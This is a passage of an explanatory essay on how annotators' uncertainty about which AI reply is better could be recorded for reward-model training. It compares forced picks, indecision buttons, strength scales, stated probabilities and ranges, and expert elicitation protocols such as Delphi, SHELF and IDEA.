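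### What ten hesitant people would record

Suppose ten people compare two replies, A and B, and each thinks there is a 60% chance that A is better. The data the developers receive depends on how these people turn 60% into a pick.

If ten people each pick the reply they think is more likely to be better, and all of them favor A, the data contain ten picks for A and none for B, whether those people were hesitant or certain. The total penalty when fitting the reward model is 10 × ln(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is A's score minus B's. The penalty is 5.1 at a gap of 0.41, 0.49 at a gap of 3, and 0.0005 at a gap of 10. Because it keeps falling as the gap grows, no gap is best, and these picks alone would push the gap up without limit. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for models that developers train directly on one-sided comparisons.

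But people may not always pick the likelier reply. If each of them picks A with probability 0.6, about six will choose A and four will choose B. The best-fitting gap for any six-to-four split is about 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 0.6. The developers therefore recover the right probability without asking anyone how sure they were. Ten picks give only a rough estimate, and a majority would choose B in about one group in six, but these errors largely cancel out over many thousands of comparisons.

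This is the random-utility objection to recording uncertainty. In a random-utility model, a reply's appeal to a person has a fixed part and a random part that changes from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever reply appeals more at that moment, so their choices can vary without their randomising on purpose. If the random parts follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the model gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, as Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*.

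The formula usually describes a population, so the randomness need not be inside each person. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the usual interpretation is that it comes from biases that differ between annotators.

The retests favour random choice over a strict rule of picking the likelier option. Hesitant people who followed that rule would never switch unless their beliefs changed. In the kidney study, participants did switch, almost only on hard decisions, and more often when the two patients were close by the participants' own standards. A random-utility model predicts this pattern.

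The evidence does not establish that how often people switch matches how sure they are. To test that, researchers would have to check whether people who say they are 60% sure of A pick it about six times in ten. Neither retest asked for probabilities. The people who never switched on a hard decision may have been certain, or hesitant but following the strict rule.

### What picks lose even if choices are random

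Even if the random-utility model is right, six picks for A and four for B could come from ten people who were each wavering, or from six who firmly prefer A and four who firmly prefer B. The kidney data suggest that firm disagreement often explains more of a split than wavering does. On the decision that split 53% to 47%, the average participant made the same choice 86% of the time. If everyone had been wavering, participants would have switched far more often.

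Picks also don't show how much is at stake. Khorasani and colleagues point out that picks reveal only the gap between two replies divided by the noise in people's judgements, so a gap of 0.41 with a noise level of 1 produces the same picks as a gap of 4.1 with a noise level of 10. Leila and Omar both gave A a 60% chance of being better, though Leila thought far more depended on the answer. If they each choose a reply as often as they think it likely to be better, both will pick A six times out of ten, and no number of picks will reveal the difference in stakes.

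In a related reply to the objection, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, this may be a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn from. But a person with no opinion can produce the same mixture of answers as a person who is torn between two serious considerations. Answers can also vary with the wording or the order of the replies, and a model should not learn to imitate that variation. A random-utility model treats all of this variation as noise around a preference.

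The objection also assumes that developers keep every pick, which they often do not. If three people each independently choose A with probability 0.6 and the developer records only the majority's choice, that choice is A with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. If the individual probability is 0.8, the majority's is 0.896. A reward model trained on majority labels would learn that people are surer, or more united, than they are. This problem does not arise when a pair has only one pick, but the model then has to infer people's hesitation from picks between similar replies.

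A reward model may not learn from preference labels where annotators disagreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of replies. After setting aside pairs where everyone answered with a tie or a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then trained reward models and found that, on held-out pairs, the models separated the two replies about as decisively when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. This happened even when they trained the models on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

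This is the most direct evidence against relying on picks alone, because the disagreement was in the training data and standard methods still failed to learn it. But it concerns disagreement between people. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of the disputed pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to things like preferred answer length or an unclear request. Nobody has shown in the same way that reward models miss one person's hesitation, although it is hard to see why they would learn that any better.

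So point preferences lose only some of the information about people's uncertainty. Large numbers of picks can show roughly how evenly people divide on a kind of question, if developers keep them all and the model can learn the pattern. They do not show who is unsure or how much depends on the answer.

### How much a stated probability could add

Even when picks contain the information, asking for a number could be more efficient. Suppose the random-utility model is right and the developer wants to estimate p, the probability that people pick A. If the developer scores each pick as 1 for A and 0 for B, a single score equals p on average but is usually far from it. Its variance, the average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p), or 0.25 when p is 0.5. Averaging n independent picks reduces that to 0.25/n.

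Now suppose that a person states a probability instead. The statement is correct on average but typically misses by 0.2 (this is its standard deviation, the square root of the variance). Its variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The number of picks that would be equally informative is given by

0.25/n = 0.04, so n = 6.25.

One stated probability is then worth about six yes-or-no answers. That number rises to 25 if the typical error is 0.1 and falls below three if it is 0.3. It also falls when the question is less evenly balanced. At p = 0.9, with a typical error of 0.2, a stated probability is worth only 0.09/0.04 = 2.25 answers.

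The most important assumption is that the statements are right on average. If they are, they are at least as informative as picks. A number between 0 and 1 with an average of p has the greatest variance when people only say 0 or 1, which amounts to making a pick.

Collecting more statements does not remove a bias they share. Suppose p is 0.6 but people say 0.7 on average, perhaps because they like to sound decisive. With one person, the stated number has an average squared error of 0.2² from scatter plus 0.1² from bias, or 0.05, against 0.24 for a pick. With 20 people, the scatter mostly averages out but the bias remains, so the error is 0.04/20 + 0.01 = 0.012, the same as for 20 picks (0.24/20). With more than 20 people, ordinary picks are more accurate. A reward model in effect averages many judgements, so a modest shared bias could do more damage than large individual errors.

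The calculation also assumes that people's errors are independent and that p is fixed. If the wording of a question pushes everyone's number upwards, averaging will not remove that shared error. For a constructed preference, p may change with the version of the question, as it did for the road safety programmes, and a precise estimate for one version would be little help in estimating p for another.

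The calculation assumes that people choose at random in proportion to their uncertainty, which may make picks look more informative than they are. If hesitant people always pick the more probable reply, their picks show only which side of 0.5 they are on, and no number of picks would recover p. Asking people would then be the only direct way to find p.

Developers may object that they could spend the money on more comparisons. This objection is stronger when people spend less time reading. In the kidney study, the median decision took six seconds. If stating a probability took another ten, each answer would take 16 seconds, and the probability would have to be worth at least 2.7 picks to justify the time. At p = 0.5, its typical error would have to be about 0.3 or less. Annotators who compare long AI responses may need two minutes to read them, so ten more seconds would add 8% to the time,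 and even a fairly poor estimate would be worth having.

A stronger version of the objection is that developers would usually rather have one answer about each of six pairs than six answers about the same pair, because a reward model has to judge replies it has never seen. The figure of six picks does not measure the value of that variety. But if reading takes up most of the time, developers would have to give up only 8% of their comparisons to make time for a stated probability on all the rest.

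### Evidence still needed

The experiments on ways of asking bear on whether people can accurately say how sure they are. To support recording uncertainty, they would have to show that a person's stated sureness predicts something, such as whether she gives the same answer next month, and that it adds to what developers can learn more cheaply. Response times cost nothing to collect, and in the kidney study they were related to whether people switched answers. Repeating some questions is also cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-item job, at 50 cents per answer, would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. A good test would collect stated sureness, response times and strength ratings from the same people, repeat the questions some weeks later, and compare how well each measure predicted who would switch.

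Testing whether a trained system behaves better would require a different kind of experiment. Developers could spend half of a fixed budget on picks alone and half on a smaller number of picks where people also say how sure they are, then train a model on each set and compare the two. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting answers by their consistency improves reward models. The same doubt applies to stated sureness until someone runs a comparison like this.

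Developers would also have to decide what counts as better. The usual test is how often a reward model predicts the choices of people whose answers were not in its training data. A model that learned that people are torn about the dying father might do no better on that test, because it would still have to predict A or B. The benefit might show up only in the assistant's behavior, for instance if it asked the woman what her father would have wanted to know before advising her to tell him.

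## Ways of asking people how sure they are, and what the answers predict

Suppose three annotators compare the two replies about the dying father. Ruth thinks A is slightly more likely to be right, and that whichever reply is right is far better than the other. Tom is certain that A is slightly better. Nell has thought it through and is certain that the two are equally good. The table shows what each would enter on six forms if everyone answered as the designer intended.

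| Question on the form | Ruth | Tom | Nell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply is better? | A | A | A or B, at random |
| Which is better, or can you not decide? | Cannot decide | A | Cannot decide |
| Is it slightly better, better or much better? (no ties) | A slightly better | A slightly better | A or B slightly better |
| If you saw this pair again next month, what is the percent chance that you would choose A? | 55 | 100 | 50 |
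| Where does the pair belong between 0 (B far better) and 100 (A far better), and how low or high could the right position be? | 55, from 5 to 95 | 60, from 58 to 62 | 50, from 50 to 50 |
| Which is better, and how certain are you from 0 to 10? | A, 2 | A, 10 | A or B, then 0 or 10 |

The first form is the usual one, and it gives Ruth and Tom the same record. Adding a "cannot decide" button separates them but groups Ruth with Nell. The strength scale groups Ruth with Tom again, and on the percent-chance form her answer is five points from Nell's. Only the range gives three clearly different records, but people have to enter three numbers instead of clicking once. On the last form, Nell's number depends on whether she thinks the question is about her pick, which was arbitrary, or her view of the replies, which was firm.

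People do not always answer as intended. Most tests of these formats come from research on kidneys, lotteries, public goods and snacks, so applying the results to annotators takes some care.

### A button for not deciding

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the same 15 pairs of kidney patients. Participants saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children, and learned that the patient not chosen would probably die within a year. One group of 60 had to choose a patient from each pair, while another group of 62 could also press "Flip a coin".

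Developers who add a button like this could count each coin flip as half a vote for each patient, on the theory that people flip when the patients seem equal, or they could discard the flips. Neither method reproduced the results from the group that had to choose, which gave 83% of its votes to the more popular patient in each pair. In the group that could flip a coin, 30% of the answers were flips. Splitting them gives the more popular patients 77% of the vote, and discarding them gives 89%.

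We can use the three figures to estimate roughly what the coin-flippers would have chosen without the button. If the two groups were alike, and the people who chose a patient would have chosen the same one anyway, about 195 of the 275 flips (71%) would have gone to the more popular patient. This suggests that the flippers leaned towards that patient, though less strongly than everyone else. McElfresh and colleagues' statistical test overstates how firm the result is, because it treats the 930 answers as independent although they came from 62 people. But some individual pairs are striking. In one, 35 of the 62 people flipped a coin, while 54 of the 60 people without that option chose the same patient.

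Some of those people may not have been in doubt. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When people have to choose, they overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most flip a coin if they can. Someone who flips a coin may be quite certain that one drink a week should not decide who lives. People could also respond differently to a button labelled "flip a coin" than to one labelled "I cannot decide", because the first is a fair way to allocate a kidney and the second describes a state of mind. A form for annotators would do better with "I cannot decide" and a separate button for "equally good".

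In a larger study, the researchers gave 132 people 40 random pairs of patients each and fitted several models to the answers to find out why people chose the coin. In each model, a person has separate scores for patient A, patient B and the coin, adds random noise to each, and presses the button with the highest total. In one model, the coin's score rises when the difference between the patients is small. In others, it rises when both patients are strong candidates, or when both are weak ones.

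Of the 106 people who flipped the coin at least once, 29 were best fitted by the small-difference model and 22 by the model in which people flip when both patients are strong candidates. Another 11 were best fitted by a model in which people flip when the patients are far apart, which the researchers had included only for completeness. A conflict model was not the best fit for anyone, but it was a strict one, in which people are reluctant to choose unless one patient is better on every feature.

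A neural network was the best-fitting model for 30 people, mostly because it memorised their answers. For the typical person, it predicted the answers held back for testing slightly worse than random guessing did. The simpler models performed similarly to one another on that test, and each had only 20 answers per person to learn from, so we can't conclude much about any one person's reasons. The study does cast doubt on whether everyone presses the button for the same reason, and a developer who wants to know someone's reason would have to ask them.

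The button can also hide which option most people favour. In an example from the paper, X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone must choose. With a third option, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people are undecided. Y wins if developers split the undecided votes equally, but X should win if most of the seven lean towards X, as the first survey suggests. Asking undecided people which way they lean would recover the lost information with one more click.

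### Strength scales

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset records how strongly an annotator prefers one reply to another as 1 ("slightly better"), 2 ("better") or 3 ("much better"). Khorasani and colleagues tested whether annotators agree more when preferences are stronger. They hid one annotator's judgement of a pair of replies and, when all the other annotators favoured the same reply, checked whether the hidden judgement did too. It did in 96.35% of the 3,236 cases where the visible judgements had an average strength between 1 and 1.5, and in all 3,929 cases where the average was above 1.5.

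This looks like good evidence that strength marks are informative, but it could also result from NVIDIA's rule of discarding pairs whose judgements lay more than two steps apart. If steps are differences between the stored numbers, the rule keeps a pair with judgements of −1, +1 and +1, but discards any pair with both a −1 and a +2, which are three steps apart. It would therefore have already removed any pair in which the hidden judgement disagreed with a stronger mark.

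The counts match this explanation. A pair with three unanimous judgements gives three test cases, one for each annotator the researchers can hide. A pair split two to one gives only one, because hiding anyone but the dissenter leaves two people who disagree. With 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split ones, there would be 2,467 pairs and 7,165 test cases, which are the audit's totals. The 118 dissents among 3,236 cases also give 96.35% agreement. Testing whether strength predicts agreement would require repeating the audit with the judgements that NVIDIA threw away.

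Even then, it would test whether different people agree, which is weak evidence of how sure any of them is. Khorasani and colleagues say explicitly that they did not test calibration. They add that a strong mark could reflect a large difference between the replies or a modest one that people can see clearly.

Strength marks also depend on the person making them, and perhaps on who trained that person, as the difference between NVIDIA's two contractors suggests. If Ruth rarely uses "much better" and Tom uses it often, the mark should count for more when it comes from Ruth. Developers can reduce the problem by comparing each annotator's marks only with that person's other marks, or by giving everyone the same few pairs and seeing who habitually uses the ends of the scale. *ResponseRank* similarly compares strength signals only within groups of similar cases. None of these methods resolves the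 confusion between Ruth and Tom in the table, because there the same words mean different things.

### Percent chances

The economist Charles Manski proposed asking for percent chances because survey questions leave out facts that could affect people's choices. A household deciding whether to pay more for fewer power cuts may not know if anybody will be working from home next winter, and it cannot express that doubt if the survey allows only a single choice. Blass, Lach and Manski (2010), in *Using Elicited Choice Probabilities to Estimate Random Utility Models*, asked electricity customers in Israel for the chances that they would choose various combinations of price and reliability.

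The Bradley-Terry formula turns a stated chance into a gap between scores. Ruth's 55% gives a gap of 0.20, but Tom's 100% gives an infinite gap, which would make any average that included it infinite. Blass, Lach and Manski therefore fitted their model to the median answer. Suppose five people say 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The median answer is 70%, which gives a gap of 0.85. If the developers replace the 100% with 99.9%, the average gap is 1.91, and if they use 99.99%, it is 2.37, but the median gap stays at 0.85.

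Households' doubts about power cuts are mostly doubts about facts. Ruth's 55 could also reflect doubts about facts if she imagines learning more about the family by next month. A form could separate these from doubts about her values by also asking what number she would give if she knew everything about the father's condition and wishes.

The electricity survey shows that people can answer this kind of question and that economists can estimate preferences from the answers. It does not show whether people who say 70% go on to choose the option seven times in ten, which is the important question for annotators.

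A common objection, that people invent precise numbers, is partly right. In *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill had 101 students judge the chance of drawing a green chip from a bag after seeing a sample of earlier draws. When the students could give a range of probabilities, 99 of them gave ranges whose average width was above zero. When they were asked for single numbers, 77% of their answers fell within the range they gave for the same bag. So most people probably have only a rough idea of the probability and pick a point within it when they have to give one number. That number is usually not arbitrary, although many of the ranges were so wide that a careless answer could easily have landed inside.

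Rounding to the nearest ten typically adds an error of about three percentage points, which hardly matters if people's answers are already off by 20. The answer 50 is a worse problem. *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) cites earlier research that interprets "50:50" in surveys as "I don't know". If so, Ruth's 55 and Nell's 50 would be hard to distinguish from the 50 of somebody who did not understand the question. A form that asks for percentages should therefore have a separate place for people to say they did not understand.

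### A range around an answer

Enke and Graeber asked 500 people recruited online to price lotteries, such as a 35% chance of winning $20, by typing the amount of money that seemed as good as each one. On the next screen, they asked "How certain are you that you actually value this lottery somewhere between" two amounts, one 50 cents below the price and the other 50 cents above it. People answered from 0 to 100% in steps of five. In an earlier version, 700 people widened a range on the screen until they were certain that it contained what the lottery was worth to them. The results were similar, but Enke and Graeber prefer the newer question because a percentage has a clearer meaning.

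These experiments are closer to questions of value than most, because nobody can look up what a lottery is worth to a particular person. Participants could still say how well they knew what a lottery was worth to them, and they were less than fully certain in more than 80% of their decisions.

People who reported more uncertainty also made more varied choices when they faced the same decision again, and Enke and Graeber describe the correlation as strong. The case for recording uncertainty needs this kind of evidence, but so far the evidence concerns lotteries.

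The objection about scale use applies here too. People were consistent in how uncertain they said they were, with a correlation of about 0.7 across repeated decisions in the same kind of task, and some of them might just dislike claiming to be sure. But a fixed habit of answering cannot explain why reported uncertainty rose every time Enke and Graeber made some problems harder, either by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions or by adding extra stages to the lottery.

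The experiments also turned up a pattern that matters for anyone using a slider. Unsure people gave answers closer to the middle. Enke and Graeber model an answer as a mixture:

answer = λ × s + (1 − λ) × d

where s is what the person's own deliberation suggests, d is a default somewhere in the middle, and λ is the weight on deliberation, which falls as the person becomes less sure. Suppose an annotator's deliberation puts A at 90 out of 100, her default is 50, and λ is 0.7. She will answer 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78. If deliberation had suggested 10, she would have answered 22. In both cases she seems to have a weaker preference than the one she was arriving at.

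If annotators behave in the same way, developers who treat slider positions as strength of preference are already recording some uncertainty without knowing it. Asking annotators for a range too would show which middling answers came from hesitation, but developers would still have to guess each person's default to undo the effect.

Enke and Graeber cannot tell from their question why someone is unsure. A participant may not know how much she likes risk, or she may know but have trouble with the arithmetic. For an annotator, the equivalent difficulty is reading two long replies and remembering the first while judging the second. An annotator who gives a wide range might be torn between honesty and mercy, or she might be tired.

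### Choosing first, then saying how sure

Unlike AI developers, economists who estimate the value of public goods can sometimes check hypothetical answers against what people actually pay. People tend to say they would pay for something more often than they do. One standard remedy is to follow up by asking how certain they are of their answer.

Champ, Bishop and colleagues asked one group of people whether they would donate towards removing roads near the Grand Canyon, and asked another group for actual donations (*Using Donation Mechanisms to Value Nonuse Benefits from Public Goods*, 1997). People who gave a hypothetical yes then rated their certainty from 1 to 10. Counting only the 10s as yes made the hypothetical donations similar to the real ones. In a later study of wind power by Champ and Bishop, the cutoff that worked was 8.

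In *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias*, Blumenschein, Blomquist and colleagues (2008) measured certainty with words instead of numbers. They offered a pharmacist-run programme to people with diabetes. The offer was real for some and hypothetical for others. People who said yes to the hypothetical offer also said whether they were "probably sure" or "definitely sure". Counting only the "definitely sure" answers as purchases removed the overstatement, but telling people beforehand that hypothetical answers tend to be too high did not. In *Using Respondent Uncertainty to Mitigate Hypothetical Bias in a Stated Choice Experiment*, Ready, Champ and Lawton (2010) found that hypothetical choices implied a willingness to pay about three times as high as real ones did, and that the excess was related to how certain people said they were.

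These results are encouraging, but they don't show that people's stated certainty predicts which of them would pay. The hypothetical answers were too high, and the correction only changes yeses to noes. Any follow-up question that removed enough yeses would bring the total down to the right level, even if it removed them at random. The cutoff was also 10 in one study and 8 in another, so researchers needed the real payments to find out where to set it. A stronger test would follow the same individuals and check whether the ones who said "definitely" were the ones who paid.

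Annotators have no obvious equivalent of a real payment, and there is no general reason to expect them to pick A too often. The follow-up question would have to show which of their picks could easily change.

In *Confidence in Value-Based Choice* (2013), De Martino, Fleming and colleagues had people choose between two snacks, rate their confidence, and separately say how much they would pay for each snack. The less confident people were, the more often they chose the snack they would pay less for. In *Explicit Representation of Confidence Informs Future Value-Based Decisions* (2016), Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues showed people the same pairs of snacks again. People were more likely to change choices they had made with low confidence, especially if their confidence ratings were generally more accurate. People's more confident choices were also more consistent, in that they less often preferred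 A to B, B to C and C to A.

In at least one kind of choice, people who say they are unsure are more likely to choose differently next time. We can reasonably expect some of this to carry over to annotation, since the question is the same and takes a couple of seconds. But choosing between crisps and chocolate is easy to understand and involves tastes people act on every day, whereas someone who has never thought about deathbeds may have little idea how stable her opinion is.

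### When the measures disagree

Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Measuring Choice Difficulty* that different measures of how hard a decision is can disagree. They compare how randomly a person chooses, how confident she is that she chose the better option, and how well she understands the decision, meaning how good her choices are on average by her own standards. Even if two of these measures agree that one decision is harder than another, the third can rank the decisions the other way round. Developers therefore can't assume that confidence, repeated choices and ranges all measure the same thing and use whichever is easiest to collect.

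This is because confidence doesn't reflect how much is at stake. If Ruth weighs the two moral views by their stakes as well as their probabilities, as in the earlier calculation, she will choose silence every time, even though she thinks it is probably the wrong choice.

Confidence and understanding coincide when every mistake is equally bad. Psychologists often design experiments this way, for instance by asking which of two clouds contains more dots and paying a fixed amount for a correct answer. Chambers and colleagues warn against applying conclusions from such experiments to economic choices. The warning also applies to annotation, where some mistakes are much worse than others.

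One proposal is to ask people how much compensation they would want for switching to the other option. In the model behind this proposal, the amount tracks understanding exactly if it reflects what the money is worth to the person. It would also distinguish Leila from Omar, who differed only in how much they thought was at stake. The method may not work outside the model, because few people are likely to name a price for changing their advice about a dying man, and some of those who do will base it on how much they need the money.

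A person's answers can also conflict across formats, as the Las Vegas gamblers' did, and Slovic took such reversals as a sign of constructed preferences. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that noise can produce much of the same pattern. Suppose 100 people all slightly prefer a safe bet to a risky one. If choosing is noisier than pricing, perhaps 60 of them choose the safe bet but 80 put a higher price on it. The two formats then differ by 20 percentage points, although everyone has the same stable preference.

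O'Donoghue and colleagues reexamined 323 older experiments and 424 newer ones. In 70 to 80% of them, people chose the safer option more often than the prices they gave the options implied. But when the researchers allowed for noise, they found that only 20% of the older experiments and 12% of the newer ones were statistically incompatible with stable preferences, even under strict assumptions.

The newer experiments, however, had collected choices and prices from the same people, which allowed a more sensitive test. Assuming that preferences and noise both follow a normal distribution, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of decisions. In roughly half the groups, people looked more cautious in their choices than in their prices, and in the other half they looked less cautious. The format therefore seems to change the answer, but no single correction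 would fix this. Developers who want to combine picks with percentages or ranges should collect both from at least some of the same annotators, because totals from separate groups can hide differences between the formats.

### Paying people to answer carefully

Annotators usually earn the same whether they think hard about how sure they are or type the first percentage that comes to mind. Chambers and colleagues note that most studies of confidence do not pay people for accuracy, and cite theoretical work suggesting that doing so would be difficult.

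The well-known way to elicit a single probability about a fact is to pay out on bets like Ana's, with the plumber on one side and the bag of balls on the other. This method doesn't work if Ana has only a range in mind. Abdellaoui and colleagues give an example with a bag of yellow and green chips in unknown proportions. Someone values a bet on yellow the same as a known 66% chance of winning, and a bet on green the same as a known 26% chance. The two add up to only 92% because she dislikes unknown odds. The same bets fit a range for yellow of 50 to 90% if she dislikes unknown odds moderately, or 65 to 75% if she dislikes them a lot.

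Their solution is to compare the bag with another container whose contents are also partly unknown. Suppose the container holds 100 balls, at least 50 of them red and at least 10 blue, and she isn't told the colors of the other 40. The chance of red is then between 50 and 90%. If she is indifferent between betting on yellow and red, and also between betting on green and blue, her range for yellow is 50 to 90%. Her dislike of unknown odds affects both sides of each comparison equally, so it cancels out.

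In the experiments, a computer searched for the matching container by offering the participant a series of choices between bets. The participant could then adjust the result with two sliders, one for the minimum number of red balls and one for blue. At the end, the computer picked one of the participant's choices, and the participant received €20 if that bet won. Each of the 233 students completed one of three experiments in an interview that took about an hour.

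The students with the bags of chips used this method for some bags and simply stated a range for others. They had seen samples of 4, 20 or 100 draws, a quarter or half of which were green. The table gives the median width of their ranges.

| Draws seen | Share green | Width from paid bets | Width when simply stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
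| 4 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Ranges from the paid bets shrank as the evidence grew. Stated ranges shrank much less, and after 100 draws that were half green, the typical stated range was still 50 points wide. People with wider ranges on one method tended to have wider ranges on the other, but the correlation was only 0.23, which is too weak to identify which annotators are unsure. Abdellaoui and colleagues take a fairly favourable view of stated ranges because of this tendency and because the two methods gave roughly similar results overall.

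It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the money. The paid method also led people through a long series of concrete choices, which may have made them think, and it is biased towards narrow ranges by design. Running the same procedure without payment would help settle this. The answer matters to developers, who could more easily ask better questions than run an hour of bets.

Every bet in these experiments depended on something people could check, such as the colour of a chip, last winter's temperature in Paris or a candidate's exam mark, but nobody can check whether honesty matters more than mercy. A bet about values would need a *reference answer*, a later event that stands in for the truth. The obvious one is Ruth's own choice when she sees the pair again next month.

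Ruth controls that event, whereas students could not influence last winter's weather. If €20 depends on her choosing A, she can choose A. Developers could hide the repeated question among hundreds of others, or pay on one of many similar pairs without telling her which, but she could still decide to favour honesty throughout. Very small stakes would reduce the temptation, but also her reason to answer carefully.

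Even an honest bet would reward Ruth for predicting her own behaviour. If she always chooses honesty and always wonders afterwards whether that was right, she could still predict her next answer with near certainty. She would win her bets with a very narrow range, and the developers would record her as one of their surest annotators despite her doubts.

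## Interview protocols from expert probability elicitation

Paying people for accuracy is difficult even when the truth will eventually be known. Researchers who need probabilities from doctors, engineers or ecologists therefore rely mostly on structured interviews that follow a fixed sequence of steps, called a protocol. Delphi, SHELF and IDEA are three of the best-known protocols. Their designers intended them for questions of fact, such as how common chronic illness will be in 2035.

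### What goes wrong without a protocol

O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes an exercise from ten of his training courses. He asked people for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who began with 8 million gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from a number they have just seen and don't adjust far enough from it.

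People also give ranges that are too narrow. In some studies where they were supposed to be 95% sure of each range, as few as 65% of the ranges contained the true value. O'Hagan thinks some of these studies exaggerate the problem, because researchers may pick trivia questions with surprising answers. But he also doubts that people can tell 95% from "almost certain". On one course, he had people imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% confident of beating, while others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of beating. The average was about 90 minutes in both groups.

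In groups, junior members defer to senior ones, and a forceful speaker can sway the others without knowing more than they do. A group that wants to agree may also become too sure of whatever it agrees on.

Bojke and colleagues (2021) reviewed remedies for these mistakes for use in health-care decisions. They found that simply warning people about narrow ranges was largely ineffective, while changing the questions helped. In one experiment they cite, students who gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a median separately were less overconfident than students who gave an 80% range in a single step. Thinking about each end separately probably brought more possibilities to mind.

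### Delphi

In a classic Delphi study, the experts fill in a questionnaire separately, without meeting. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts answer again, sometimes for several rounds. Delphi originally collected single estimates, but the European Food Safety Authority has a version that collects a probability distribution from each expert and combines the distributions with a formula at the end.

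Anonymity keeps the most outspoken person from swaying the others, but it also makes misunderstandings harder to notice. When the food authority first tried its version, the answers showed that experts had either not read or not understood the emailed instructions.

Experts' answers often move closer together over the rounds, but this does not necessarily make them more accurate. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) cites reviews that found convergence without greater accuracy. Greater accuracy seems to depend on experts seeing one another's reasons as well as their numbers.

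### SHELF

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, brings the experts together. O'Hagan developed it with Jeremy Oakley, and O'Hagan's *SHELF* page dates the first version to 2008. For example, he used it in a 2014 workshop for a British government project, where five experts judged how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035.

The experts spent the morning training, answering a practice question and reviewing a dossier of evidence so that they wouldn't rely on whatever they happened to remember. They also had to agree on exactly what the quantity meant. Each expert then privately wrote down a lowest and highest plausible value. In SHELF, the facilitator tests this range by asking experts to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside it. An expert who would believe the report, rather than suspect a mistake, should widen the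 range. Each expert then gave a median and two other points that divide the range into equally likely parts.

Next, the facilitator revealed the answers and asked the experts to explain why their answers differed. Facilitators encourage quiet members to speak and stop people from repeating themselves. They also watch for an argument that seems stronger only because two people have made it.

The group then has to settle on one distribution. Experts who disagree cannot honestly say they share one belief, so in SHELF the facilitator asks them what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion. O'Hagan says that, in his experience, experts have always reached agreement on this. To keep them from just negotiating a compromise between their medians, the facilitator may switch to asking for the observer's probability that the answer lies above or below certain values.

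In 2014, the group gave a probability of 0.2 to a rise of more than 4%, although only one of the five members had privately given it less than 0.25. O'Hagan says the group had reasons for this, but the written record doesn't include them, and he accepts that a reader would rightly wonder about the result. When a group ends up surer than its members were, readers need the reasons to tell whether the members learned something or gave in.

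### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Participants look into a question and answer it privately. They then see everyone's answers and discuss the differences, in person or online. Afterwards they answer again, anonymously, and the organisers combine these second answers with a formula, so participants don't have to reach agreement.

For a quantity, such as how many of 100 patients will recover on a new drug, each participant answers four questions:

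1. What is the lowest plausible number?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How likely is it that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

The fourth question makes people look at their range again. Bojke and colleagues cite a study of epidemiologists and ecologists in which participants widened their ranges when they had to answer this question and could then revise.

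It also lets analysts convert everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose someone gives a low of 20, a high of 50 and a best estimate of 30, and is 60% sure of the range. To get a rough 90% range, an analyst can multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower end becomes 30 − 1.5 × 10 = 15 and the upper end 30 + 1.5 × 20 = 60. This assumes that the range grows in proportion to the person's confidence, which is convenient but may not be true.

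In the IDEA protocol, experts give only a lowest, highest and best probability for an event that will either happen or not. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest and highest probabilities have no precise meaning when the event can happen only once, and say the main reason to ask for them is to improve experts' thinking about the best estimate.

### Quantiles and chips

A facilitator can draw out a distribution by asking for *quantiles*, which are values with a given share of the probability below them. Ana, who was waiting for the plumber, would first give her median, three o'clock. The facilitator would then ask her to suppose he comes before three, and to split that period into two equally likely parts. If her probability is spread evenly within each period she described, she would split it at ten past two. The same question about the time after three gives a quarter past four.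 These three times are the quartiles, which divide her probability into four equal parts.

Or Ana could place 20 chips, each representing a 5% chance, in bins marked with times. For the five periods in her original forecast, she would use four, six, six, three and one. In *How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons’ Beliefs*, vets did this with 5p coins and adhesive putty to show their beliefs about cure rates for footrot in sheep.

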